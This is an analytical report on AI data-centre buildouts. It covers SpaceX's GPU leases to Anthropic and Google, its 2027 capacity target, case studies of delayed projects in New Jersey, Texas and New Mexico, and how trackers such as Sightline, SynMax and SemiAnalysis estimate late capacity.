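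### Renting the GPUs to other companies

By the summer of 2026, SpaceX's competitors were using much of this capacity. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which it described as having more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. The agreements also cover part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

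Payments like these are useful evidence of delivery. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that one unnamed customer accounted for about $1.52 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, and says the customer was probably Anthropic. Two months at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion. The customer paid about 60 percent of that, which is consistent with the GPUs arriving in stages.

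Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for another 110,000 GPUs. Robonomics calculates in *SpaceX*, its analysis of the prospectus, that this is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, compared with roughly $5 for Anthropic, whose share includes many older chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that Google's first payment depended on SpaceX delivering the GPUs by 30 September, and that until then Google could take fewer or withdraw. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts over the summer, which is enough for an order of that size but doesn't prove that Google received the GPUs.

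These contracts allow a rough estimate of how many GPUs SpaceX has left for its own use. Robonomics infers that Anthropic rents about 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 in addition to all of Colossus 1.

| User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Colossus 1 | 276,000 |
| Anthropic, Colossus 2 | about 240,000 |
| Google | about 278,000 |
| Both sites, June 2026 | 1,388,000 |

The tenants' share is 57 percent of the June total, or about 48 percent if Google's GPUs were all added after June. SpaceX uses the rest to train its own Grok models and to supply Cursor, a maker of coding tools that it bought in 2026. The split depends on an inferred number and could change within months because of the notice periods.

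An estimate of how large a model SpaceX could train should therefore start from about half of the capacity it has built. An estimate of Anthropic's computing should include the GPUs it rents, and an industry total should count those GPUs only once. The rented share may grow, since SpaceX plans to reserve most of its future capacity for outside customers, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*.

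### The target for the end of 2027

On an earnings call in August 2026, Musk said that SpaceX's computing capacity at the end of 2027 should be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5. On 20 October the company raised this target to 13 gigawatts or more, according to a later *SpaceX, Adding It Up* post by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The new target fits two other figures from the October call. Johnsen expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and the company was confident of adding another 10 in 2027, according to the headline of a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

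Fortune (2026) reported that in August Musk gave a larger "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and thought that delays would still leave close to 15. Power and cooling can be ready long before the GPUs, so reaching 15 gigawatts on that measure would not meet the computing target.

The October target can be written as a checkable claim: "On 31 December 2027, SpaceX's Nameplate Compute Draw, as defined in its June 2026 filing, is at least 13 gigawatts." SpaceX has been reporting this figure every quarter, so the answer should be public in early 2028. The claim specifies the June 2026 definition because a later one could include cooling or capacity that SpaceX only rents. Meeting the target would show that the GPUs were installed, but not that they were all working.

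Past growth suggests that SpaceX will have less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Its total rose from 0.4 to 1.7 gigawatts in the 15 months to the end of September 2026, a factor of 4.25. The same growth over the next 15 months would bring it to about 7.2 gigawatts. The company added 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.3 in the third. To reach 13, it would have to grow by a factor of 7.6, adding an average of 2.3 gigawatts a quarter.

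Spending would also have to grow. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost at at least $225 billion in 2027, or about $56 billion a quarter, while SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis still consider 10 gigawatts in 2027 realistic. They expect Nvidia to help finance the chips, and customers to pay very high prices for capacity that SpaceX can supply within three to five months.

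Their argument addresses the financing better than the construction. SpaceX would have to add ten gigawatts in 12 months, which is about ten times what Colossus 2 had after 16 months. Some of the sites are at an early stage. Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven only in late October 2026 (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Thirteen gigawatts therefore looks unlikely. The August target, read literally, is more than 7.5 gigawatts, and getting near that would need growth only slightly faster than before.

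The first test is whether SpaceX has 2.5 gigawatts installed on 31 December 2026. To get there, it must add 0.8 gigawatts in a single quarter, twice what it added in its best quarter so far that year.

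## Phases that came late, moved or were dropped

Abilene's later buildings slipped by months, but the site still ended up with far more GPUs than reportedly planned. Other projects have gone less well. Nebius's builder in New Jersey underestimated how long it takes to equip a building, and Core Scientific lost time in Texas to redesigns and bad weather. Oracle's campus in New Mexico is waiting for a gas pipeline that has no approved route. OpenAI has halted national projects in Britain and Norway.

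### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius is building a 300-megawatt campus in Vineland, New Jersey, to serve Microsoft. The developer, DataOne, had no track record of building data centres in the US. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, pieced together the project's schedule from DataOne's public posts, Nebius's earnings calls and satellite images.

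| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Result | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | About 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December | Still late in early 2026 |

How late the 50 megawatts came depends on which target you measure against. DataOne also aimed to deliver that whole first building within four months, by July, and missed that target by six or seven months.

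DataOne tried to save time with precast concrete and prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, but the cooling, electrical and plumbing work inside took far longer than the shell, so DataOne had sped up a step that wasn't delaying the GPUs. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added about two months, according to a LinkedIn post by an executive leading the project.

The company said the building would be ready sooner than it was. In June 2025, DataOne moved the first delivery to August. In September, the executive said that the 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered, but images from that month show only enough chillers for 25 megawatts being installed on the roof. The chillers for the other half were still not in place on 15 December. Counting the chillers in September would have shown that at least half the building would be late.

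A forecaster who relied on the March targets would have overestimated the site's capacity at the end of 2025 by a factor of four. But ten or eleven months for 50 megawatts is still faster than the typical 12 to 18. A forecast based on typical build times, counted from March 2025, would have put delivery between March and September 2026, one to eight months too late. The best forecast would have been a date between the developer's target and the industry norm.

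Power has since become the larger problem. DataOne arranged to buy 400 megawatts of engines from a Norwegian maker of cruise-ship engines, but opponents have repeatedly blocked the plant's air permit. If DataOne can't get a permit as a "minor" source of pollution, it will have to apply as a "major" one, which Cleanview expects would take years.

The site has been running on temporary equipment instead. Thermal drone footage from August 2026 showed more than 60 unpermitted generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer (Simon, 2026, *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*). By October, DataOne had received a $1 million fine. According to public records described in *REVEALED* (Simon, 2026), the generators had been polluting for nearly a year before state regulators stepped in, so they probably started at about the same time as the first 25 megawatts.

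The fine is small compared with the value of the computing. If the first building has 50 megawatts of IT power and uses chips like those at Abilene, it holds about 24,000 GPUs. Even at $2.40 an hour, the rental price of an older H100, these GPUs would bring in about $1.4 million a day. An order to switch off the generators would cost much more than the fine, and forecasts for this site should allow for such an order.

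### Core Scientific at Denton

Core Scientific, which became known for mining bitcoin, has been turning a mining site at Denton, north of Dallas, into an AI campus of about 260 megawatts. It leases the campus to CoreWeave, which owns the GPUs, and OpenAI is the likely user.

In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Core Scientific first promised only to "begin" delivering capacity to CoreWeave, at Denton and elsewhere, by the end of June 2025. It kept that promise in May 2025 by delivering 8 megawatts, about 3 percent of the Denton campus.

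Core Scientific had more trouble with its next commitment, to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. When it gave that date in its results for the last quarter of 2024, it also disclosed permitting problems and a redesign to suit changes in Nvidia's GB200 systems, and announced plans to expand Denton by 70 megawatts. In May 2025 it said it was still "on track" for the 250 megawatts, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In its next quarterly report, it mentioned delays from weather and construction but gave little detail.

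Core Scientific (2025) then held no third-quarter earnings call because CoreWeave's deal to buy it was pending, so investors lost their usual chance to ask about Denton. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal at the end of October. A satellite image from 29 October showed several buildings at Denton without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that CoreWeave would report delays.

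In December, The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind had stopped contractors from pouring concrete at CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, for about 60 days over the summer. Completion was delayed by several months, and later design changes made the delay worse, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). A transformer fire may also have contributed, but neither Knuhtsen and colleagues nor Wang's *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (2025) treats it as confirmed.

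The campus filled up over the next six months, as the dated record in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) shows.

| Date | IT power at Denton | Share of 262 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | 8 MW | 3% |
| 31 December 2025 | 67 MW | 26% |
| 2 March 2026 | 131 MW | 50% |
| 3 July 2026 | 262 MW | 100% |

The target of 250 megawatts seems to have covered every site that Core Scientific was preparing for CoreWeave, so Denton's share of it is unclear. If all of Denton was due by the end of 2025, it slipped by six months. Early in 2026 Core Scientific had energised 350 megawatts across its sites but was billing for only about 200, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*, a stock-news summary. The company had therefore energised more than the 250-megawatt target but was billing for less.

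Even the billable figure may overstate the number of working GPUs. Epoch AI's figure of 67 megawatts at the end of December would support about 26,000 Blackwell GPUs. Two weeks later, The Energy Mag reported that CoreWeave had deployed 16,000 there for OpenAI. Those 16,000 may have been a single batch, or CoreWeave may still have been filling halls it was already paying for.

Knuhtsen and colleagues blame inexperience, arguing that a seasoned builder would have allowed for such problems in the schedule. That seems partly fair, because rain is an ordinary risk, and even if every lost day of concrete work delayed the finish by a day, the weather would explain only about a third of a six-month slip. But Nvidia's redesign of the GB200 would have affected any builder preparing halls for those chips.

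### What the delay did to CoreWeave's forecasts

On its November 2025 earnings call, CoreWeave blamed a third-party developer that was behind schedule. When an analyst asked whether this was Core Scientific, chief executive Michael Intrator declined to name the developer. He said that electricity was plentiful but that "powered shells", buildings with power and cooling that are ready for servers, were in short supply.

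CoreWeave's guidance for 2025 changed as follows.

| | Before | After | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion | −3% |
| Capital spending | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion | −40% |

Capital spending fell so much because CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service. Until then it appears as "construction in progress", which rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave had already bought much of this hardware and was waiting for somewhere to put it. An outsider estimating computing capacity from chip sales would have counted those GPUs months too early.

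CoreWeave's revenue changed little because the delay affected only the last weeks of the year. The customer also agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

Intrator expected the "overwhelming majority" of the delay to be over by the end of March 2026. Only half of Denton was running at the start of that month, and it reached full size in early July. If he meant Denton, he was probably too optimistic by about three months.

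CoreWeave as a whole did better.

| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% |
| 30 September 2026 | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW | About 37% |
| 31 December 2026 | Over 1.85 GW (guidance) | – | – |

CoreWeave's earlier guidance for the end of 2026 was 1.7 gigawatts of active power, and it reached that level a quarter early. It added about 200 megawatts in the third quarter and needs about 150 more in the fourth to meet its current guidance, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). In November, CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast but left its guidance for active power unchanged. Higher prices explain most of the increase in forecast revenue, so it isn't a sign of more GPUs.

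The active share fell over the summer because CoreWeave signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts, over four times what it switched on.

Intrator also argued that delays would matter less as the company grew. Denton's 262 megawatts equalled 44 percent of CoreWeave's active power in September 2025, but about 15 percent a year later. The same six-month delay would now affect a much smaller share of CoreWeave's total power, although it would be just as bad for a customer relying on that site.

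### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

As part of Stargate, Oracle plans to lease a 2.45-gigawatt campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing the site, known as Project Jupiter, and Oracle has put the total investment at up to $165 billion. The site is to generate all its electricity from gas supplied through a single pipeline, which has not been built.

The dates for the campus and its pipeline have drifted apart.

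| Source | What was due | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original public schedule | Campus operating | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Pipeline contract, September 2025 | Gas | 15 August 2026 |
| Oracle, June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Pipeline company, August 2026 | Gas | 1 February 2027 |
| Energy Aspects, August 2026 | Gas | Second half of 2027 at the earliest |

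The first obstacle was the air permit. In November 2025, the developers applied to run two separate gas plants, each with stated emissions just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source. State regulators replied in December that one plant was capable of emitting up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and moved their decision from April to July.

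Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and the new plan would emit only about 37 tons a year. This made the air permit easier to justify, but regulators had not granted one by mid-July, and the site still needed the gas.

Transwestern, the pipeline company, had hoped for a fast federal approval that is available only if nobody objects. On 20 March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) filed a protest because the state's historic preservation office had not given its approval. Transwestern failed to resolve the protest within the 30 days allowed. On 15 May FERC opened a full review, which normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*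 (2026), a Russian trade report on SemiAnalysis's work. That would put a decision between November 2027 and May 2028, and construction would come after that.

Transwestern has few ways around this. It conceded that the pipeline doesn't qualify for an exemption from federal review. A landowner refused one route around state land, and another is only an idea. In July, the state land commissioner again rejected the original route, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue it would bring (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

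Oracle has given different accounts to different audiences. In May it told FERC that approval was urgent and that any delay would endanger the project's overall goals. On 14 August Transwestern announced a delay of five and a half months, and an Oracle spokesperson said that Jupiter remained on schedule. Both statements appear in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期* (杨), from a Chinese financial news site. The campus was originally due to operate by the end of 2026, so "on schedule" can be true only of the later schedule. In September Oracle warned others involved in the project that power might be late but kept its start date, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times story.

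The dispute was still going on in October, when New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). He was already criticising its content, which may mean that FERC is moving faster than usual. A few days later, Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that Oracle was considering trucking in gas.

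Trucks could supply gas for only a small part of the site. SemiAnalysis estimated that they could support 100 to 200 megawatts at best, and that 100 megawatts would need about 55 tankers a day. At that rate, the full campus would need almost one tanker a minute. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, equivalent to about 4.9 gigawatts. If the fuel cells convert half of that to electricity, they would produce 2.45 gigawatts, roughly what the full campus needs.

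Trucked gas could still affect how a forecast resolves. One Abilene building needs about 147 megawatts of facility power, so Oracle might be able to hand over a building of that size in the first half of 2027 if it gets the air permit and secures the trucks. It could then say that delivery had begun on time, even though more than 90 percent of the campus would still lack fuel.

Full capacity by mid-2027 looks very unlikely. SemiAnalysis's date of 2029 is a reasonable central estimate if FERC takes the usual time, though a political settlement over the state land could make it earlier. Josh Garcia, an analyst at Energy Aspects, saw a risk that the pipeline would be cancelled if it made no real progress within months. If it were cancelled, Oracle would need a different source of power or a different site.

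### Stargate UK and Stargate Norway

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for national projects, which are much smaller than the American campuses. Stargate UK was to start with 8,000 GPUs and grow to 31,000. By June 2026 the companies behind Stargate had halted their planned data centres in Britain and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026).

A halt is less final than a cancellation, because the companies could restart the projects or another tenant could take over the sites, as Microsoft did with the Abilene expansion. MEED mentions energy costs, permitting and strained grids as general constraints on the industry, but does not link any of them to the decisions in Britain or Norway.

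The British project would have added little to OpenAI's total. At Abilene, 8,000 GPUs would not fill one hall, and the whole plan of 31,000 would take up about 60 percent of one building, or about 8 percent of the campus. The halt matters much more for a forecast of computing in Britain.

A forecaster should have allowed for some chance that even the first 8,000 GPUs would never arrive, because a company short of money or power can drop a small overseas site more easily than its main campus.

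### How the causes differ

Construction problems delayed Vineland and Denton by months. Jupiter may be delayed by years because it lacked approvals, and its builders could not get those faster by hiring more people.

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a definite source of power and the necessary permits. Denton was an existing mining site with land and a power supply, so under this rule it would have counted as likely to be built. It was built, about six months late. Jupiter had its campus site but no fuel supply or air permit. The rule is much more useful for predicting whether a project will be built soon than for predicting the month.

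Some projects miss their dates because the dates were never realistic. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City with 300 megawatts due in 2026, and satellite images have since shown no work on the site. APR Energy announced a first phase for early 2026 while it was still looking for a developer and a customer.

A forecaster can also mistake an expansion plan for a missed deadline. Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site at San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 megawatts due by the third quarter of 2026. Some public estimates listed the full 1.2 gigawatts for 2026, which Cloudburst never promised. The company later moved the 50-megawatt phase to the fourth quarter, and in June 2026 work on the shell had not begun. That phase will almost certainly be late, but only its 50 megawatts should count as a missed deadline.

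Financial problems can also stop a project. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. MEED reports that they delayed it in May 2026, after talks with the government about guaranteed payments for capacity broke down. In West Virginia, the British company Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic could leave if Nscale fails to fund the data centre or misses its delivery deadline. Nscale could therefore lose its tenant over a short construction delay.

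| Project | Main cause | Slip | Earliest public warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | Late suppliers and slow fitting-out | 4–5 months for the first 50 MW | March 2025: four-month target from a builder new to the US | Delayed |
| Denton | Redesign, weather, inexperience | About 6 months, if all of it was due in 2025 | Early 2025: company disclosed permit and design problems | Delayed, contract value kept |
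| Project Jupiter | Air permit and gas pipeline | Up to 6 months by Oracle's guidance, 2–3 years by SemiAnalysis's estimate | December 2025: regulators disputed the emissions figures | Delayed, and could still be lost |
| Stargate UK and Norway | Unclear | No new date to measure | Unclear | Halted for OpenAI, unclear for the industry |

Cases chosen because they were late show how long a given problem can delay a project, but not how many projects have that problem. For example, SemiAnalysis found that most of CoreWeave's sites other than Denton were on time, and so correctly predicted the company's guidance for 2026. Those sites received far less press coverage than Denton.

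## How much planned capacity arrives on time across the industry

Several research firms track planned data centres, including those that go well, and count how many are behind schedule. Their estimates for 2026 differ widely, mostly because they track different projects.

### The main counts

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm, which predicted in February 2026 that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would not come online by December. Its list has 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts, all announced since January 2024. About 140 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. About 5 gigawatts of that was under construction, and the other 11 had only been announced.

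*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) counts a project as late if it won't be finished until at least 2027. A project due in January 2026 could therefore slip by 11 months and still count as on time, while a one-month slip would make a December project late.

The prediction is hard to reconcile with the construction figure. If 30 to 50 percent is late, 8 to 11 gigawatts arrives in 2026, so 3 to 6 gigawatts has to come from projects that Sightline didn't count as under construction in February. Yet Sightline puts typical construction times at 12 to 18 months, too long for a project started after February to finish that year. Either its forecast was too optimistic or its construction count missed some active sites.

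Sightline's figures for 2025 are more useful because they describe what happened. Of 110 projects due that year, 26 percent ran late and another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). A forecaster should count both groups as late, for a total of 36 percent. In Sightline's own announcement, the 26 percent is a share of capacity, but in press reports it is a share of projects. The two shares would be equal only if the late projects were, on average, as large as the others.

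SynMax's satellite count covers only the United States. According to Delfineo (2026), a news-summary site, the Financial Times reported on 17 April 2026 that almost 40 percent of projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. This was a prediction, and Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Oracle told the newspaper their sites were on schedule. Tom's Hardware also described satellite images from early April that showed work on only one building at the ten-building Stargate campus in Shackelford County. SynMax thought crews might finish that building by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic.

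In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expected 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to arrive on time. The American Public Power Association breaks this down as about 60 percent for the next year and about 50 percent for the next two years. Martucci (2026) still cited the estimate at the end of September in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

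The data company IIR Energy lists about 37 gigawatts of US capacity for 2027. Land clearing had not begun for about 20 gigawatts of that as of 4 August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). SynMax's *Placing the Bust*, which uses IIR's list and data from ten days later, puts that figure at about 14 gigawatts, or 39 percent. Neither source explains the difference.

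Most of the uncleared capacity will miss 2027, because the median US project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* notes that half the projects once promised for the end of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, 18 months ahead. SynMax expects 2027 completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, close to the 22 gigawatts with cleared land in its August figures. The forecast holds only if nearly all of those sites finish in time or others replace them.

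| Count | Region | Sample | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, result for 2025 | World | 110 projects | Delayed or re-dated | 36% |
| Sightline, February 2026 | World | 140 projects, 16 GW, due in 2026 | Not online in 2026 | 30–50%, forecast |
| SynMax, April 2026 | US | Projects due in 2026 | Over three months behind | Almost 40%, forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | US | Capacity due within two years | Not online on time | 40–50%, forecast |
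| IIR and SynMax, August 2026 | US | About 37 GW due in 2027 | No land cleared yet | 39% or 54% |

Some sources appear to agree only because they repeat Sightline's forecast, and a forecaster should treat them as one count. In April, Bloomberg applied Sightline's data to US projects, and TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* then said in its headline that nearly half of US data centres planned for 2026 were "canceled or delayed". Sightline had forecast delays, and it knew of only nine cancelled projects in its whole database, according to Axios. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the same forecast to a firm called Currence, with the same 777 projects and the same figures of 16 and 5 gigawatts.

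In an October column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) cites Currence for the claim that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had yet to break ground. If that count was current in October, at least half of those projects will not be finished in 2026, but it may have come from the February data.

### One list followed to its deadline

The best evidence comes from following a fixed list of projects until their due dates pass. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* did this for the 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that IIR Energy listed on 8 September 2025 as due by 30 June 2026. About half of that capacity, 5.5 gigawatts, arrived on time. SynMax seems to have published the result shortly before the end of June, so it may have missed a few projects that opened in the last days of the month.

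SynMax also estimated an earliest and a median completion date for each project, based on satellite images and how long past builds took. The table groups the projects by how the promised date compared with those estimates. SynMax published the first two rows, and the third is the totals minus those two.

| Promised date | Projects | Capacity | Late, by capacity | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
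| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| All others | 117 | 5.5 GW | About 13% | – |

Because of rounding in the totals, the 13 percent could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent, but the gap between the rows is far too large for rounding to explain. The share of projects that were late was probably higher than the share of capacity. SynMax sells these forecasts and designed the test itself, but the pattern makes sense because a developer that has only just cleared its land can't open a large building a few months later.

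The list also missed a lot of construction. About 10 gigawatts came online by June 2026, and SynMax attributes 5.3 gigawatts of that to projects that IIR added after September. (The parts add up to slightly more than the total because SynMax rounds them.) A project can hardly go from idea to operation in under ten months, so crews were presumably already working on most of these in September.

As a forecast for the whole industry, the 11 gigawatts would have been only about 10 percent too high, even though the list was wrong about half the capacity it named.

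### How the choice of list changes the shortfall

Two firms can track the same deliveries and report very different shortfalls if one counts all announced capacity and the other counts only capacity under construction. Suppose developers have announced 18 gigawatts for a given year, of which 10 are under construction and 8 are little more than announcements. By December, crews have finished 9 of the 10 gigawatts, and nothing has happened at the other sites.

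| What the firm compares deliveries with | Planned | Delivered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything announced for the year | 18 GW | 9 GW | 50% |
| The list after developers move 4 GW of unbuilt projects to later years | 14 GW | 9 GW | 36% |
| Only what was under construction | 10 GW | 9 GW | 10% |

The 50 percent figure is right for judging whether to believe an announcement, and the 10 percent figure is right once a satellite image shows the steel frame.

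The middle row matters because companies often change their dates without announcing it. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says the company now records both the original date and the current one for this reason. A tracker that keeps only the current date will show fewer late projects as the deadline approaches, even if construction hasn't sped up.

SynMax's own figures for 2026 have varied in this way. In September 2025, SynMax expected delays for over 8 of the 35 gigawatts due in 2025 and 2026, a little under a quarter (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). In January 2026, it projected that capacity for the year would fall at least 4 gigawatts, or 18 percent, short of a 22.6-gigawatt target (*Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, 2026). In April, it compared about 10 likely gigawatts with the more than 30 that developers had once claimed for the year, a shortfall of two thirds. In August,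 it found that only 10 percent of the capacity still due in 2026 showed no ground activity.

These figures are compatible because the April one counts every date developers had ever promised, while the August one leaves out projects they had already rescheduled. The August figure also reflects only whether work had begun, so some of the other 90 percent will still be late.

The outlook for 2027 improved over the same months. SynMax found no land clearing at 79 percent of the 2027 pipeline in January, over 60 percent in April, and 39 or 54 percent in August. Much of this decline must reflect real progress, since SynMax saw developers clear land for roughly 46 gigawatts between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Changes to projects' planned dates may explain some of the rest.

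Satellite counts can also miss work that is under way. SynMax's *UK Data Center Delays are Coming* reported that over 40 percent of British projects due by the end of 2027 had not broken ground, and gave a 40-megawatt site near Glasgow as its main example. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* later corrected the Glasgow example, because a fuller search of the company's image archive showed that crews had cleared the land in January 2026 and put up the first structures in June.

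### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a reply to the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was late or cancelled. They accept that some projects are late, and they documented the problems at Vineland, Denton and Project Jupiter. But they object to the list behind the claim, which they say consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, many by developers with no experience, and leaves out much of what the big cloud companies build for themselves. Their satellite data showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone, while Sightline's figure for the whole country was 5 gigawatts.

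SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the capacity Sightline flagged was never going to arrive in 2026. The projects had been announced but not started, and often lacked financing, a grid study or equipment on order. Getting from a land purchase to a working data centre can take more than four years, so SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, and its 2026 forecast doesn't change when they fail.

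The same is true of most projects stopped by local opposition, according to SemiAnalysis. Four Indiana counties have passed moratoriums on new data centres, but none of the four had any. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, has less than 5 megawatts planned. Experienced developers also hold land in several places, and many withdraw a proposal before a vote and build where there is less opposition.

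As evidence, SemiAnalysis cites its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026. Over six months, that forecast changed by about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for rented sites.

SemiAnalysis sells a dataset that competes with Sightline's, and its article advertises that dataset throughout. SynMax and Sightline also have a commercial interest, since they sell their data partly by warning customers about delays.

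A stable forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it could have been wrong from the start without SemiAnalysis having noticed yet. It already allows for delays, so it can't show how often developers keep their promises. And if it measures total year-end capacity, a small revision can hide a larger change in new capacity. If new sites made up a quarter of the total, a 5 percent cut to that total would remove a fifth of the year's additions.

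Sightline's record for 2025 is harder to dismiss, because those projects had reached their deadlines. Speculative announcements may account for some of the delays. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline, told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. Sightline's list also starts in January 2024, so its projects due in 2025 had less than two years between announcement and deadline. The list omits older and better-prepared projects, which probably makes the 36 percent too high for the industry as a whole.

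But experienced builders were late too. QTS, an established developer, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction after QTS's deadline to bring it online, the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis's argument about unrealistic announcements explains roughly two fifths of the late capacity on SynMax's fixed list. Of the 5.5 gigawatts that missed their dates, 2.2 came from the 12 projects whose dates were earlier than SynMax thought possible. Without those projects, the late share falls from 50 percent to 38 percent (3.3 of 8.8 gigawatts). Most of the other 3.3 gigawatts belonged to projects that a fast builder could have finished on time.

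SemiAnalysis has a stronger case on total capacity, because unlisted projects made up for most of the late ones. Its forecast for 2026 may still be too optimistic. SynMax quotes that forecast as 21 gigawatts of US additions, which is more than Sightline's entire worldwide list and twice what SynMax considered likely in April. The 10 gigawatts that came online in the ten months to June 2026 amount to about 12 a year, so additions would have to speed up sharply in the second half to reach SemiAnalysis's figure. Full-year counts should settle the question in early 2027.

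News since October is mixed. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* acknowledges the delays and cancellations but reports that construction starts are still rising steeply. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a count of 16 US projects stopped by local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

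Those 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion of investment, enough to buy about 2 gigawatts with chips or about 6 without them. The loss in that one quarter was therefore between 1 and 3 percent of the roughly 240 gigawatts of disclosed US projects.

### Duplicate requests and data centres that are not for AI

Requests for electricity are a much worse guide to what will be built than lists of projects. Goldman Sachs' analysts point out that developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. If a developer requests a gigawatt in each of three states and builds in one, a count of requests will show two thirds of the capacity as cancelled, even though the developer built everything it meant to.

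In Texas, for example, the grid operator ERCOT was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users in April 2026, on a grid whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Data centres made up over 87 percent of those requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the data-centre requests to be phantom demand, which would leave about 46 gigawatts, or 13 percent of the data-centre total. By June, ERCOT had approved only about 9 gigawatts of large loads of all kinds to start drawing power.

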